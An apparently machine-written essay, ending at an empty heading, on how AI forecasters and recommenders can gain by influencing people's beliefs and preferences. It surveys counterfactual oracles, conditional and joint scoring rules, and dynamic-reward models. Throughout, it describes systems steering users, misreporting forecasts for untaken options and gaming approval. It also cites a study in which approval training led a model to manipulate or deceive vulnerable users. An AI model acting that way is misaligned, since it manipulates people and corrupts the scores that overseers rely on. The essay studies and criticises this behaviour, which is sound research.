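If Ana never hears the forecast, the system has no reason to announce a false one. But suppose it still chooses which of two reading lists she gets. She endorses giving with probability 0.3 after reading household budgeting guides and charity evaluations, and with probability 0.9 after reading accounts of lives saved. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with the first list and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with the second. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore cuts its expected loss by more than half if it chooses the accounts of lives saved.

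Every forecast in this example is true, and the scoring rule is doing exactly what its designers intended.

The forecaster gains from certainty in either direction. A list of charity scandals that brought Ana's probability down to 0.1 would also score 0.09. A balanced list that brought it to 0.5 would score 0.25, the worst an honest forecaster can do. The logarithmic rule also rewards certainty, with expected losses of about 0.61 at a probability of 0.3 and 0.33 at 0.9.

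Ana's certainty does not prove that the list misled her. People sometimes become surer for good reasons as they learn more, and the accounts of lives saved may contain facts she would have wanted. But the system would get the same score if the list had made her certain by leaving out everything inconvenient, so rewarding accuracy does not favor an informative list over a misleading one.

### The counterfactual oracle

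Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on oracle AI tried to remove the forecast's influence altogether. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. The system always makes a forecast, but on some randomly chosen occasions the operators erase it before anyone reads it, and they score the system only on those occasions. An erased forecast can't affect the outcome used to score it, so the scoring rule works as intended again. The best report is then the probability that the event happens when nobody reads the forecast.

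For Ana that probability is 0.3. Suppose the operators erase one forecast in ten. Of a thousand people like her, about 100 hear nothing, and around 30 of them endorse giving. Those 100 cases train the system to report 0.3. The other 900 people hear "0.3", which raises their probability of endorsing giving to 0.35. The forecast is therefore too low for everyone who hears it, although it would have been correct if they hadn't heard it.

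The design also needs each case to be separate. If the system made a new forecast for Ana every week, erasing the third forecast would not undo what she heard in the first two weeks. A system that took account of later scores could then improve them by announcing an early forecast that made her more predictable in the weeks when the operators erased its forecast.

If the operators erase the forecast but still give Ana the reading list that the system chose, the system can choose the accounts of lives saved, forecast 0.9 and get the better score in the erased cases. To prevent this, the operators would also have to replace the list with a standard one in those cases, so that the system's choice of list had no effect on its score. But someone else would have to write the standard list, and the forecast would describe what Ana concludes after reading that list rather than the one she usually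 gets.

### What Ana's view without the AI would be

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions. When someone asks what would happen if they never learned the answer, reading the answer makes that assumption false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they are no longer in. Heitzig argues that influence is the reason to consult an oracle at all, and that the danger is letting the system choose among several self-consistent answers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule.

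The objection is right about forecasts that people use for planning. A charity estimating how many of the 900 people will give should not plan on 30 percent. The objection has less force if Ana wants to know where her own thinking was heading before she heard a forecast. The correct answer to that question is 0.3, and it remains correct after she learns it. She could also compare it with a forecast of what she will do after hearing a number, to see how much the number is likely to sway her.

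That comparison is clear only because the two situations differ in one respect. Ana reads the same list for the same month and either hears a number or doesn't. It is much harder to say what her view would be without the AI if she reflects with it every day, asks it questions and has it find and summarise her reading. Her conclusion would depend on what she did instead. She might use a search engine, talk to her sister, consult a different AI system or read nothing. Each of these could lead to a different probability, and none would simply be her own view with the AI's influence removed.

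If she has used the system for years, it has already supplied some of the arguments she finds obvious and the comparisons she tends to make, and a month without it would not remove them. Losing access could also affect her, since someone who expects an answer and gets none may become suspicious or give up on the question. An experiment that switched the system off would therefore measure how its users think when it is missing, which could differ from how they would think if they had never had it.

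A counterfactual forecast can still be useful if its conditions are explicit, as in "what Ana would conclude after a month with this standard list and no forecasts". But it cannot provide the neutral endpoint defined earlier, because a different standard list could lead Ana to a different conclusion.

### Forecasts conditional on the response

Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. If officials hear a forecast of many Covid-19 cases, they impose social distancing and there are few. If they hear a forecast of few cases, they do nothing and there are many. Either forecast turns out to be wrong. But a forecaster can say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without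 it, and both statements stay true whatever the officials do.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through what officials do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call a target forecast-invariant when the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the response is known. They prove that if one knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the target is forecast-invariant.

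The reading lists fit this pattern if Ana doesn't see the forecasts. The forecast "0.3 with the budgeting guides, 0.9 with the accounts of lives saved" is true whichever list she gets. An announced forecast doesn't fit, because it affects Ana directly. Only her own thinking comes between the number and her conclusion, and nobody can set that in advance. One could ask for her probability given each number she might hear, but the full set of answers would just describe how she reacts to each number. Someone would still have to decide which number to tell her.

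Even when a true conditional forecast exists, it may not be the one that scores best. Suppose a librarian sees the two forecasts and gives Ana whichever list should leave her closer to undecided. If the system honestly reports 0.3 for the budgeting guides and 0.9 for the accounts of lives saved, the librarian chooses the budgeting guides, and the system's expected loss is 0.21. If it instead reports 0.05 for the budgeting guides, the librarian chooses the accounts of lives saved. The forecast of 0.9 for those is accurate, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Since Ana never reads the budgeting guides, nobody finds out that the 0.05 was false.

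Boeken and colleagues adapt a similar example from Othman and Sandholm, in which a false forecast about an option nobody takes reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19. They also prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts in general, even for a forecast-invariant target.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. The best-scoring single forecast for these patients is exactly 70 percent, which is not above the threshold, so they don't get the care. If the unit instead asks for forecasts with and without the care, the best-scoring answer is 90 percent without it and a higher number with it, which makes the care look harmful. The patients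 again go without the extra care, and the 90 percent forecast is correct.

### Changing what the score pays for

Boeken and colleagues examine two fixes. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast. A bonus for accuracy can be added if it is too small to change which action looks best. This suits a hospital, but Ana has no agreed measure of a good result, and a system rewarded for her satisfaction could gain by changing what satisfies her.

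The other repair removes the reward for certainty. Expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, plus the uncertainty of the outcome. The uncertainty term rewards the system for making outcomes predictable. If the developers penalize only the gap, honest forecasts for both reading lists have zero loss, so the system gains nothing by picking the more predictable list. This repair also works for announced forecasts. In the table above, the loss from the gap is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 0.4, so the self-consistent forecast of 0.4 now scores best.

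The difficulty is that nobody observes the gap. Ana either endorses giving or doesn't, and one answer can't show whether her probability was 0.3 or 0.9. Boeken and colleagues estimate it from repeated cases. If n people get the same list and the same forecast p, and a share s of them endorse giving, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the true gap when n is at least two. But it requires several people similar enough to Ana to count as repetitions of her, and the system must make the same forecast for all of them. The more a system tailors its materials to one person, the fewer such people there are.

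The result also assumes that the forecaster knows how people respond. Suppose it thinks the budgeting guides are equally likely to lead to 0.1 or 0.5. Its best forecast is then 0.3, with an expected gap of 0.04 even after the uncertainty term is removed. If it is sure that the accounts of lives saved lead to 0.9, it can still improve its expected score by choosing them. The forecaster is therefore still rewarded for giving Ana materials whose effects it knows well, even though it is no longer rewarded for making her certain.

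Choosing at random can also help. If the librarian gives each list some chance of being used, and the developers divide each score by that chance, rarely used lists count for more when Ana gets them. The expected total is then 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 whatever chances the librarian sets, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking bad actions at random. A hospital, for example, couldn't withhold care on a coin toss, though a library could hand out reading lists that way without much harm.

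### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two forecasters and scores each by how much better it does than the others. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the results always add up to zero. If both give honest forecasts for the two reading lists, both lose 0.21 when Ana gets the budgeting guides and 0.09 when she gets the accounts of lives saved. The difference is zero in either case, because making her easier to predict helps both forecasters equally.

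Competition also exposes false forecasts about the list that nobody would otherwise have read. Suppose one system gives the librarian a forecast of 0.05 for the budgeting guides and its rival gives 0.3. Under one of the decision rules Hudson studies, the librarian judges each list by the more attractive of its two forecasts. The budgeting guides still look more balanced at 0.3, so Ana gets them. The system that forecast 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.2725 against its rival's 0.21, so its net score is −0.0625.

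Hudson proves that under such a rule honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that neither system can gain by changing its report alone. Hudson also proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would most prefer if they knew the truth. By another theorem, no other kind of symmetric scoring rule (one that doesn't favour particular outcomes in advance) can give this incentive for honesty. Hudson infers that the incentive is unlikely to appear by accident.

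The theorems concern forecasts about options, but a similar calculation works when Ana hears the numbers herself. Suppose two systems each announce a forecast and she responds to the average, with the original slope of 0.5. If one announces 0.4 and the other announces 0, she hears an average of 0.2 and her probability is 0.3. Their expected losses are 0.22 and 0.30, so the system that announces 0 lowers her probability but does worse than its competitor by 0.08. If both announce 0.4, neither gains by changing its forecast. Competition leads them to the self-consistent forecast here, though that still differs from the 0.3 she would reach without hearing any forecast.

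Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the models gain from influencing a simulated decision-maker's choice. Without the competitive score, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the competitive score, accuracy rose for all the actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

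The method has some gaps when applied to Ana. The theory assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. If one knew more about how people respond to the accounts of lives saved, it could gain from having her read them. The options also have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, which leaves the forecaster free to influence what the diner orders. Similarly, forecasts about two lists leave open which article Ana reads first and how the system introduces it.

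A deeper difficulty is that the decision-maker must already be able to rank the possible results. The librarian could do this, having the simple aim of leaving Ana close to undecided. But if Ana chose a list because it would probably lead her to endorse giving, she would be acting on a preference she had reserved a month to examine. Joint scoring can make the forecasts about both lists trustworthy, but it can't determine which list she should read.

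### A predictor trained only on past data

All these remedies address a system that chooses forecasts by their expected score. Some researchers doubt that a predictor would learn to do this if developers trained it only on historical data. Its forecasts can't change that data, so training never rewards it for influencing an outcome.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument on this point for a design called Scientist AI. They keep the training data fixed and forbid using a forecast's later effects to reward the predictor or to choose between versions of it. They argue that, under stated assumptions, a dangerous predictor is unlikely to emerge. This is a weaker claim than the one in *AI Safety* (2026), which says that these restrictions remove the predictor's incentive to manipulate people. The proof by Bengio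 and colleagues concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A slight bias in what one person hears about charity would probably fall outside it, so in Ana's case the argument rests mainly on the predictor not being rewarded for its forecasts' effects.

Oesterheld and colleagues also think that such a system might never learn to take its own effects into account. They show that even training on live outcomes can avoid rewarding influence, if each update treats the outcome as given and only adjusts the system towards forecasts that would have fitted it better. Under suitable conditions, this leads to self-consistent forecasts. But they point out that developers will still indirectly favour learning methods that influence people if they try out several and keep the one with the best total score after deployment.

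This could happen with Ana. Suppose a company tests two versions of its system on a thousand users each. Both make honest forecasts and neither has any aim beyond prediction, but the first happens to recommend the budgeting guides and the second the accounts of lives saved. The first has an average loss of about 0.21 and the second about 0.09, so the company keeps the second. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection. But a rule inside one company would not stop customers from choosing between companies on the same basis, and Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering.

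Hudson names other ways it could arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Or it might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy and keep that aim in a setting where it can affect the outcome. Historical data alone don't determine what a model will do in that setting, because aiming for accuracy and describing the evidence give the same forecasts as long as nobody reacts to them.

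The evidence so far comes from toy models. In a second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to influence the decision-maker and stopped rewarding them for it, which resembles training on historical data alone. Their influence declined, but faster and further when two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed. This suggests that removing the reward may be a slow way to undo the influence once a model has learned it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that never had the reward would start influencing the decision-maker.

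A predictor with no incentive to steer people would still influence those who heard its forecasts. With Ana's second reaction function, retraining that began with people who had heard no forecast lowered the prediction from 0.3 to 0.1. No version of the predictor would have gained anything by moving her, yet people like her would end up endorsing the choice to give a third as often as they would have without the forecasts.

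## A system judged by the preferences it has changed

A forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by making Ana easier to predict. Developers instead train most assistants and recommender systems to provide what users click on, choose or rate highly. Such a system can influence its score by changing what Ana approves of, because she will then use her changed preferences to judge the actions that changed them.

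### Preferences that the AI can change

Computer scientists often describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each transition, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that the person always wants the same things.

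Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of mental states the person can be in. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person gives, when in mental state θ, to action a taking the world from s to s′. A mental state here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

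When the system gives Ana a reading list, that action changes what she has read, which is part of s, and may also change how much she values giving, which is part of θ. She could then score the same list differently at the end of the month than at the start.

The agent still needs a single total to maximize, so someone has to decide which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid this decision by treating Ana's preferences as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on them. Either each step is scored by the preferences she has at that step, which is one of the possible answers, or the question is still open.

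### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back. These are his scores:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

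Each version of Bob also has a view about what the system should do when he is the other version. The original Bob wouldn't want the system to show him the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system runs for ten steps and Bob scores each step as it happens. If the system never shows him the material, he gives every step 10, for a total of 100. If it always shows him the material, he gives the first step −100 and each of the other nine 100, for a total of 800. A system that maximizes the total will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Three steps are enough for this to happen, because the total is then 100 with the material and 30 without it. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system doesn't show him the material.

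No plan is best for both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no plan is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

### Which Bob should decide

The paper compares eight definitions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. Three of them give these totals for Bob over ten steps:

| Whose preferences count | Never show the material | Always show it | What the system does |
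|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 | never shows it |
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 | always shows it |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 | always shows it |

Judging by current preferences resembles how recommender systems learn from clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change whenever the person's average score afterward would be higher than the best average available without it.

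Someone who favours current preferences could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off. This reply assumes that two versions of a person score things on the same scale, so that their scores can be added. Adding them also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could protect himself over ten steps by scoring his first exposure below −800, but the conspiracy theorist he becomes could then raise his own scores, and so on.

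Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it even more freedom, because his original objection no longer counts. Even if there is only one step, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. A chatbot can get a good rating by being helpful, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information.

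Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and pulls him back if he changes his mind. This standard can also reward influence that the person's original preferences don't cover. In a contrived example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and so drinks two. His situation improves from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but the anxious Charlie rates it −5.

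Another option is to judge the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it excludes any improvement that needs the system's help. It also doesn't prevent the assistant from making Charlie anxious. A stricter version requires preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. That rules out manipulation, but it would also stop a tutor from getting a student interested in chemistry.

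Designers can also make a system consider only the next step. Such a system would leave the original Bob alone, but it would still serve clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but longer horizons can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile for the system.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight definitions. It permits a plan only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the permitted plans, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, the only permitted plan is to do nothing. The same would be true in many real settings, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

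Even this standard allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious. Charlie rates drinking two units above drinking one, whether he aims for two, three or four. No version of him compares being calm with being anxious, because the model includes no direct way for him to score a change in his own preferences.

### Why Ana's later view does not settle the matter

Under the remaining definition, one set of preferences counts as the right one. Choosing Ana's view at the end of a month's reflection is a problem because the system has chosen what she reflects on, even though she will know more by then and will have had time to think.

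In the example of the two reading lists, 300 of a thousand people like Ana endorse giving after reading the budgeting guides, and 900 do after reading the accounts of lives saved. At the end of the month, the system asks each of them which list they are glad to have read, or would rather have read. Suppose those who endorse giving choose the accounts and the rest choose the guides.

| List they read | Prefer the budgeting guides | Prefer the accounts of lives saved |
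|---|---|---|
| Budgeting guides | 700 | 300 |
| Accounts of lives saved | 100 | 900 |

Most readers of either list endorse the one they got. A system that maximizes this approval would choose the accounts of lives saved, because 900 readers endorse that list and only 700 endorse the other. It would score equally well with a list of charity scandals that left only 100 people in favour of giving, if the other 900 were glad to have read it. High approval shows that a list persuaded its readers and that they don't mind, but it doesn't show that they would have approved after reading something else.

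These readers may have thought hard for a month about everything they were given, and no one need have deceived them. Asking them to read both lists before judging would be an improvement, since they could compare the two. But someone would still have to choose the lists and their order, and a third list might change the vote again.

The designer could instead use the view of an imagined Ana who is fully informed and perfectly calm, as some philosophical accounts of idealized preference suggest. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state. Even if we knew what Ana would want in that state, a system that served those wants could move the real Ana further from it, just as Charlie's assistant made him anxious in order to give him what he wanted.

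### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use Bob's numbers in another example, about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

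Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system to show Bob conspiracy theories. Yet the two cases have exactly the same states, actions and scores, so a rule that uses only those must treat them alike. Judging by initial preferences protects Bob but also keeps Diana inactive. She gets moving if the rule uses final preferences instead, but then Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

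One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's, and that a fuller description would include it. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that developers could capture every morally relevant detail by asking people for scores. Still, the difference seems to lie in details that the model omits. Diana may have installed the trainer herself on a day when she had energy, and she may be able to switch it off. Bob may have had no idea that the system was changing him. The table of scores doesn't record these facts about how the change happens.

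### Performative power and legitimate change

Ammann (2023) began a series of essays on this problem by arguing in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. She judges a change of values by the process that produced it. A change is illegitimate if the person couldn't determine its course and correct it along the way, or if something seriously impeded their ability to do so. In the abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that locked in Ana's opening view would fail the second requirement.

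A later essay in the series, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, connects this test to performative power, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study competition in digital markets. Performative power is roughly the largest average change that a firm running an algorithmic system could cause in its users with any of the actions open to it. Suppose a company now gives people like Ana the budgeting guides. Switching to the accounts of lives saved would raise their probability of endorsing giving from 0.3 to 0.9, and switching to the charity scandals would lower it to 0.1. Measured by the change in that probability, the company's performative power is 0.6, even if it never switches.

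A firm with a lot of performative power can steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Ammann argues that when this power changes people's values, the change is illegitimate because users take no meaningful part in it and the platform weakens their ability to change course, by choosing the order of what they see and exploiting what holds their attention. She also expects the pressure for predictability to make people's values simpler. For example, an assistant might get better at guessing what someone wants to eat by narrowing their tastes until they always order a burger and fries.

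The test distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's if she controls the trainer and he doesn't know what is happening to him. Performative power alone can't distinguish them, because it measures only the size of a possible change. Legitimate influence can also be large, as when a good teacher shapes a class or a public health campaign changes how a whole country feels about smoking. Showing that a change is illegitimate takes further evidence about what the people affected knew and could control.

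Ana's case is harder. She chose to use the system and can stop at any time, which counts in the system's favour. But she may not know that another list would probably have led her elsewhere, which makes it difficult to correct her course. A person whose values have changed may also be able to go back but no longer want to. The converted Bob could stop watching, but he likes what he sees. His conversion might pass the test if only the ability to go back matters. If his wish to go back matters too, we again have to decide which Bob's wishes count.

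### Planned and unplanned influence

In a comment on Ammann's 2023 essay, a researcher who had worked on recommender systems objected that these systems don't necessarily make people more predictable. Most of them, the researcher wrote, looked for the item a user was most likely to engage with next. Clickbait can get a user to click and still make that user harder to predict later. Platforms may also narrow what people watch even if no part of the system is optimized to do so, much as television changed how people got their information.

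The commenter thought that most people's real worry was planned influence, where a system plans to change people because doing so serves its objective. This can happen without a profit-seeking firm, because even well-meaning developers will misstate which changes are acceptable, and a system trained over many steps may then learn that changing the user is the easiest way to get a high score. The commenter also thought performative power was poorly suited to studying the problem, because it measures how far a firm can move people in one step, while values change over many steps.

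Bob's case supports the argument about planning, since the system leaves him alone over two steps and converts him over three. There is also some experimental evidence that training for approval can produce targeted influence. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which a safety-trained model was trained further to get a thumbs-up from users. The model's ratings rose, but it also learned, in rare cases, to manipulate or deceive particular users. One example involved Pedro, whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. The experiment shows that a system can learn to treat people differently according to their weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about whether such treatment would change what they value over months.

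Ammann largely agreed with the comment, but replied that whether influence counts as planned depends on what one includes in the system doing the planning. A recommender may plan only one step ahead, while the company running it keeps whichever version earns the most and so selects for influence that the recommender never planned. She argued that as advanced AI takes over more decisions across the economy, this could happen without any one system being responsible.

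Her reply seems right, and it makes the distinction less useful for deciding which influence to accept. Repeated retraining could change Ana's view a great deal even if no version of the predictor gained from the change. Planned influence can also be welcome, as when a therapy chatbot helps someone out of a pattern of thought they want to escape. Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their formal definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal plan changes how the person's preferences develop, whether or not the change helps the system.

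The distinction between planned and accidental influence is more useful for judging how bad things could get. A planning system can look for whatever works on a particular person and try something else when that fails, so its influence is likely to grow with its abilities. Accidental influence can also be large, but it doesn't tend to grow in this way. Ammann's test is better for deciding whether a given change was acceptable, because it depends on the person's control over the change and applies whether or not anything planned it.

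### Preferences as something to govern

Later work has taken up the idea that alignment should deal with how preferences develop. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which changes in people's moral judgements an AI system should follow. It argues that developers should account for legitimate changes but may want to ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires understanding why the judgements changed. It suggests considering whether people deliberated over all the information they were given. That would help to exclude careless answers, but it wouldn't detect a slanted reading list, since Ana could deliberate over every item on it.

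*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes methods that fix on one set of values, or on a user's currently inferred preferences, and ignore later change. It treats rewarding an AI for acting against a user's true preferences as a failure of alignment. This describes Bob's case well if we already know which of his preferences are true. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function, or that anyone could find it if it existed.

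The most detailed proposal comes from Kanwal and Tran, who treat preferences as a changing state that designers should help to govern. The system tries to improve a person's wellbeing within several limits on how it may change them. One limit requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, doesn't strongly regret the path they took. Alone, this would have the same problem as the vote among Ana's readers, but a second limit restricts the influence itself. For each time t it measures

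Δ(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time t with the system and under a baseline

Neither Δ(t) at any one time nor its sum over the whole period may exceed a set maximum.

Suppose we apply this limit only to Ana's probability of endorsing giving at the end of the month, and allow a maximum difference of 0.2 from the baseline. If the baseline is a month with the budgeting guides, her probability is 0.3, and the accounts of lives saved break the limit by raising it to 0.9. If the baseline is a human adviser who would have given her those accounts, her probability is 0.9, and the budgeting guides break the limit. Kanwal and Tran write that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves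 something like addiction.

The formula also compares averages, which can hide large changes. If preferences are recorded as a single number, a system that made half its users passionate about giving and the other half firmly unwilling to give could leave the average unchanged.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the limits and the distance measure unspecified, and say these depend on both evidence and moral commitments. Their framework therefore assumes a criterion for acceptable change and provides a way to apply it. The part that depends least on the baseline is a rule that the system must not increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This rule would count against a list of true stories that left Ana with a false idea of how often charities fail. But Kanwal and Tran restrict the rule to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it provides no basis for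 choosing between two lists that leave her equally well informed but lead her to different conclusions.

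## An adviser who has thought everything through

Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence need a baseline. Some philosophers have proposed a standard that seems not to need one, which is what Ana would want for herself if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. An AI system that could predict what this imagined Ana would advise might seem to have found a conclusion that is Ana's own and that nobody steered her towards.

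### What the adviser was meant to achieve

The idea of an adviser who has thought everything through began as a fix for a simpler view, that something is good for a person just because the person wants it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) starts from this simpler view. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. The simpler view implies that drinking it would be good for him.

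Richard Brandt's answer was to rely on the desires people would have after "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant confronting a desire with the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt tells the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

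However, fully informed people may lack desires that would be useful to the rest of us. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know, and so wouldn't want to look it up. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want their actual self to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. If Lonnie understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead.

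This account allows a person to be wrong about what is good for them without making anyone else the judge. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that when we learn a drink is poison and stop wanting it, the new desire seems better than the old one, and the information seems to have made it better. Yet the adviser's wishes are still based on the person's own. Railton also hoped to explain value entirely in terms of natural facts, such as facts about Lonnie's body and what he would want if he understood it. It seems that a machine could learn to predict facts of that kind.

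### Someone has to take in the information

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the hope that a person could survey all the lives open to them. On her argument, Ana's adviser would need to know what it would be like for Ana to be a committed giver, or to spend the money on herself and her family. The adviser would have to imagine living each life, because a list of facts about it wouldn't be enough, and that takes certain emotional capacities.

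Ana may not have those capacities. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser can't fully grasp how uncomfortable this makes them without empathizing with them. If the person herself has little empathy, informing her adviser gives the adviser different concerns, and the person may not care what this more sensitive woman wants for her. Rosati doesn't insist that the adviser be the same person in the ordinary sense. Shemmer reports that Rosati would give the informed view authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person seek it. But she also warns that so many changes could give the adviser traits the person would find repugnant.

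The adviser must then compare the lives. Comparing peach ice cream with licorice is easy, because eating one doesn't change your ability to taste the other. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of steady indifference to them are harder to compare, because each takes a certain sort of person to appreciate it. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

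The order of experiences matters too. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) recalls an example from Sobel's 1994 attack on these theories. Nobody can try all their possible first kisses, because after several, the next can't be experienced as a first. To avoid this, an adviser might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad.

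Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist. Rosati's argument also applies only to complete information. Most of it wouldn't apply to an adviser who knew as much as Ana is capable of knowing, and that adviser would resemble the person in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals about who to become are already among her motivations, so an adviser who starts from those motivations need not ignore them. These replies make the adviser less strange, but if the adviser can't know everything, someone has to decide what she learns.

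### What a machine would have to simulate

A comment under crazy88's post describes how a machine might predict what an adviser would say. It would build an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, replace the person's beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again. This works well for someone about to drink bleach thinking it is water, because it corrects the belief about what is in the glass and leaves the wish for water unchanged.

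The method needs beliefs and values to be stored separately. Carlsmith's 2021 essay contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal is written in one place in its program. You could give that robot any amount of knowledge and check that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such place, and the same page might both teach Ana something new about malaria and make her care more about it. A machine that simulates her adviser therefore has to simulate a series of changes in Ana and put them in some order.

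The system also can't check its prediction of what this adviser would say. A forecast of what Ana will endorse after a month can be compared with her answer when the month ends, but no fully informed Ana will ever give an answer. Neither the scoring rules nor the self-consistency test for published forecasts can therefore show whether the system has predicted her adviser correctly. Developers could test it on small improvements in people's knowledge, but success there wouldn't show that it could predict the effects of much larger ones.

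Suppose Ana nevertheless receives a message saying that her informed self wants her to give. Shemmer finds such a message suspicious. Ana would need reason to believe that it described a version of herself, that this version was informed and rational, and that it wanted this for her. He concludes that an adviser should give only advice that could be justified to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. A warning that a glass contains petrol meets this standard, because anyone can test the glass. But someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream cannot verify that an informed self is right to recommend vanilla.

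Shemmer's requirement seems too strict for ice cream, since you lose little by trying a spoonful. It is more convincing when a machine advises Ana about a pledge. She can check whether a charity's accounts are in order, but to find out whether she would be glad of the pledge after ten years, she would have to keep it that long, and by then she might have become someone who is glad of it.

### Why idealize at all?

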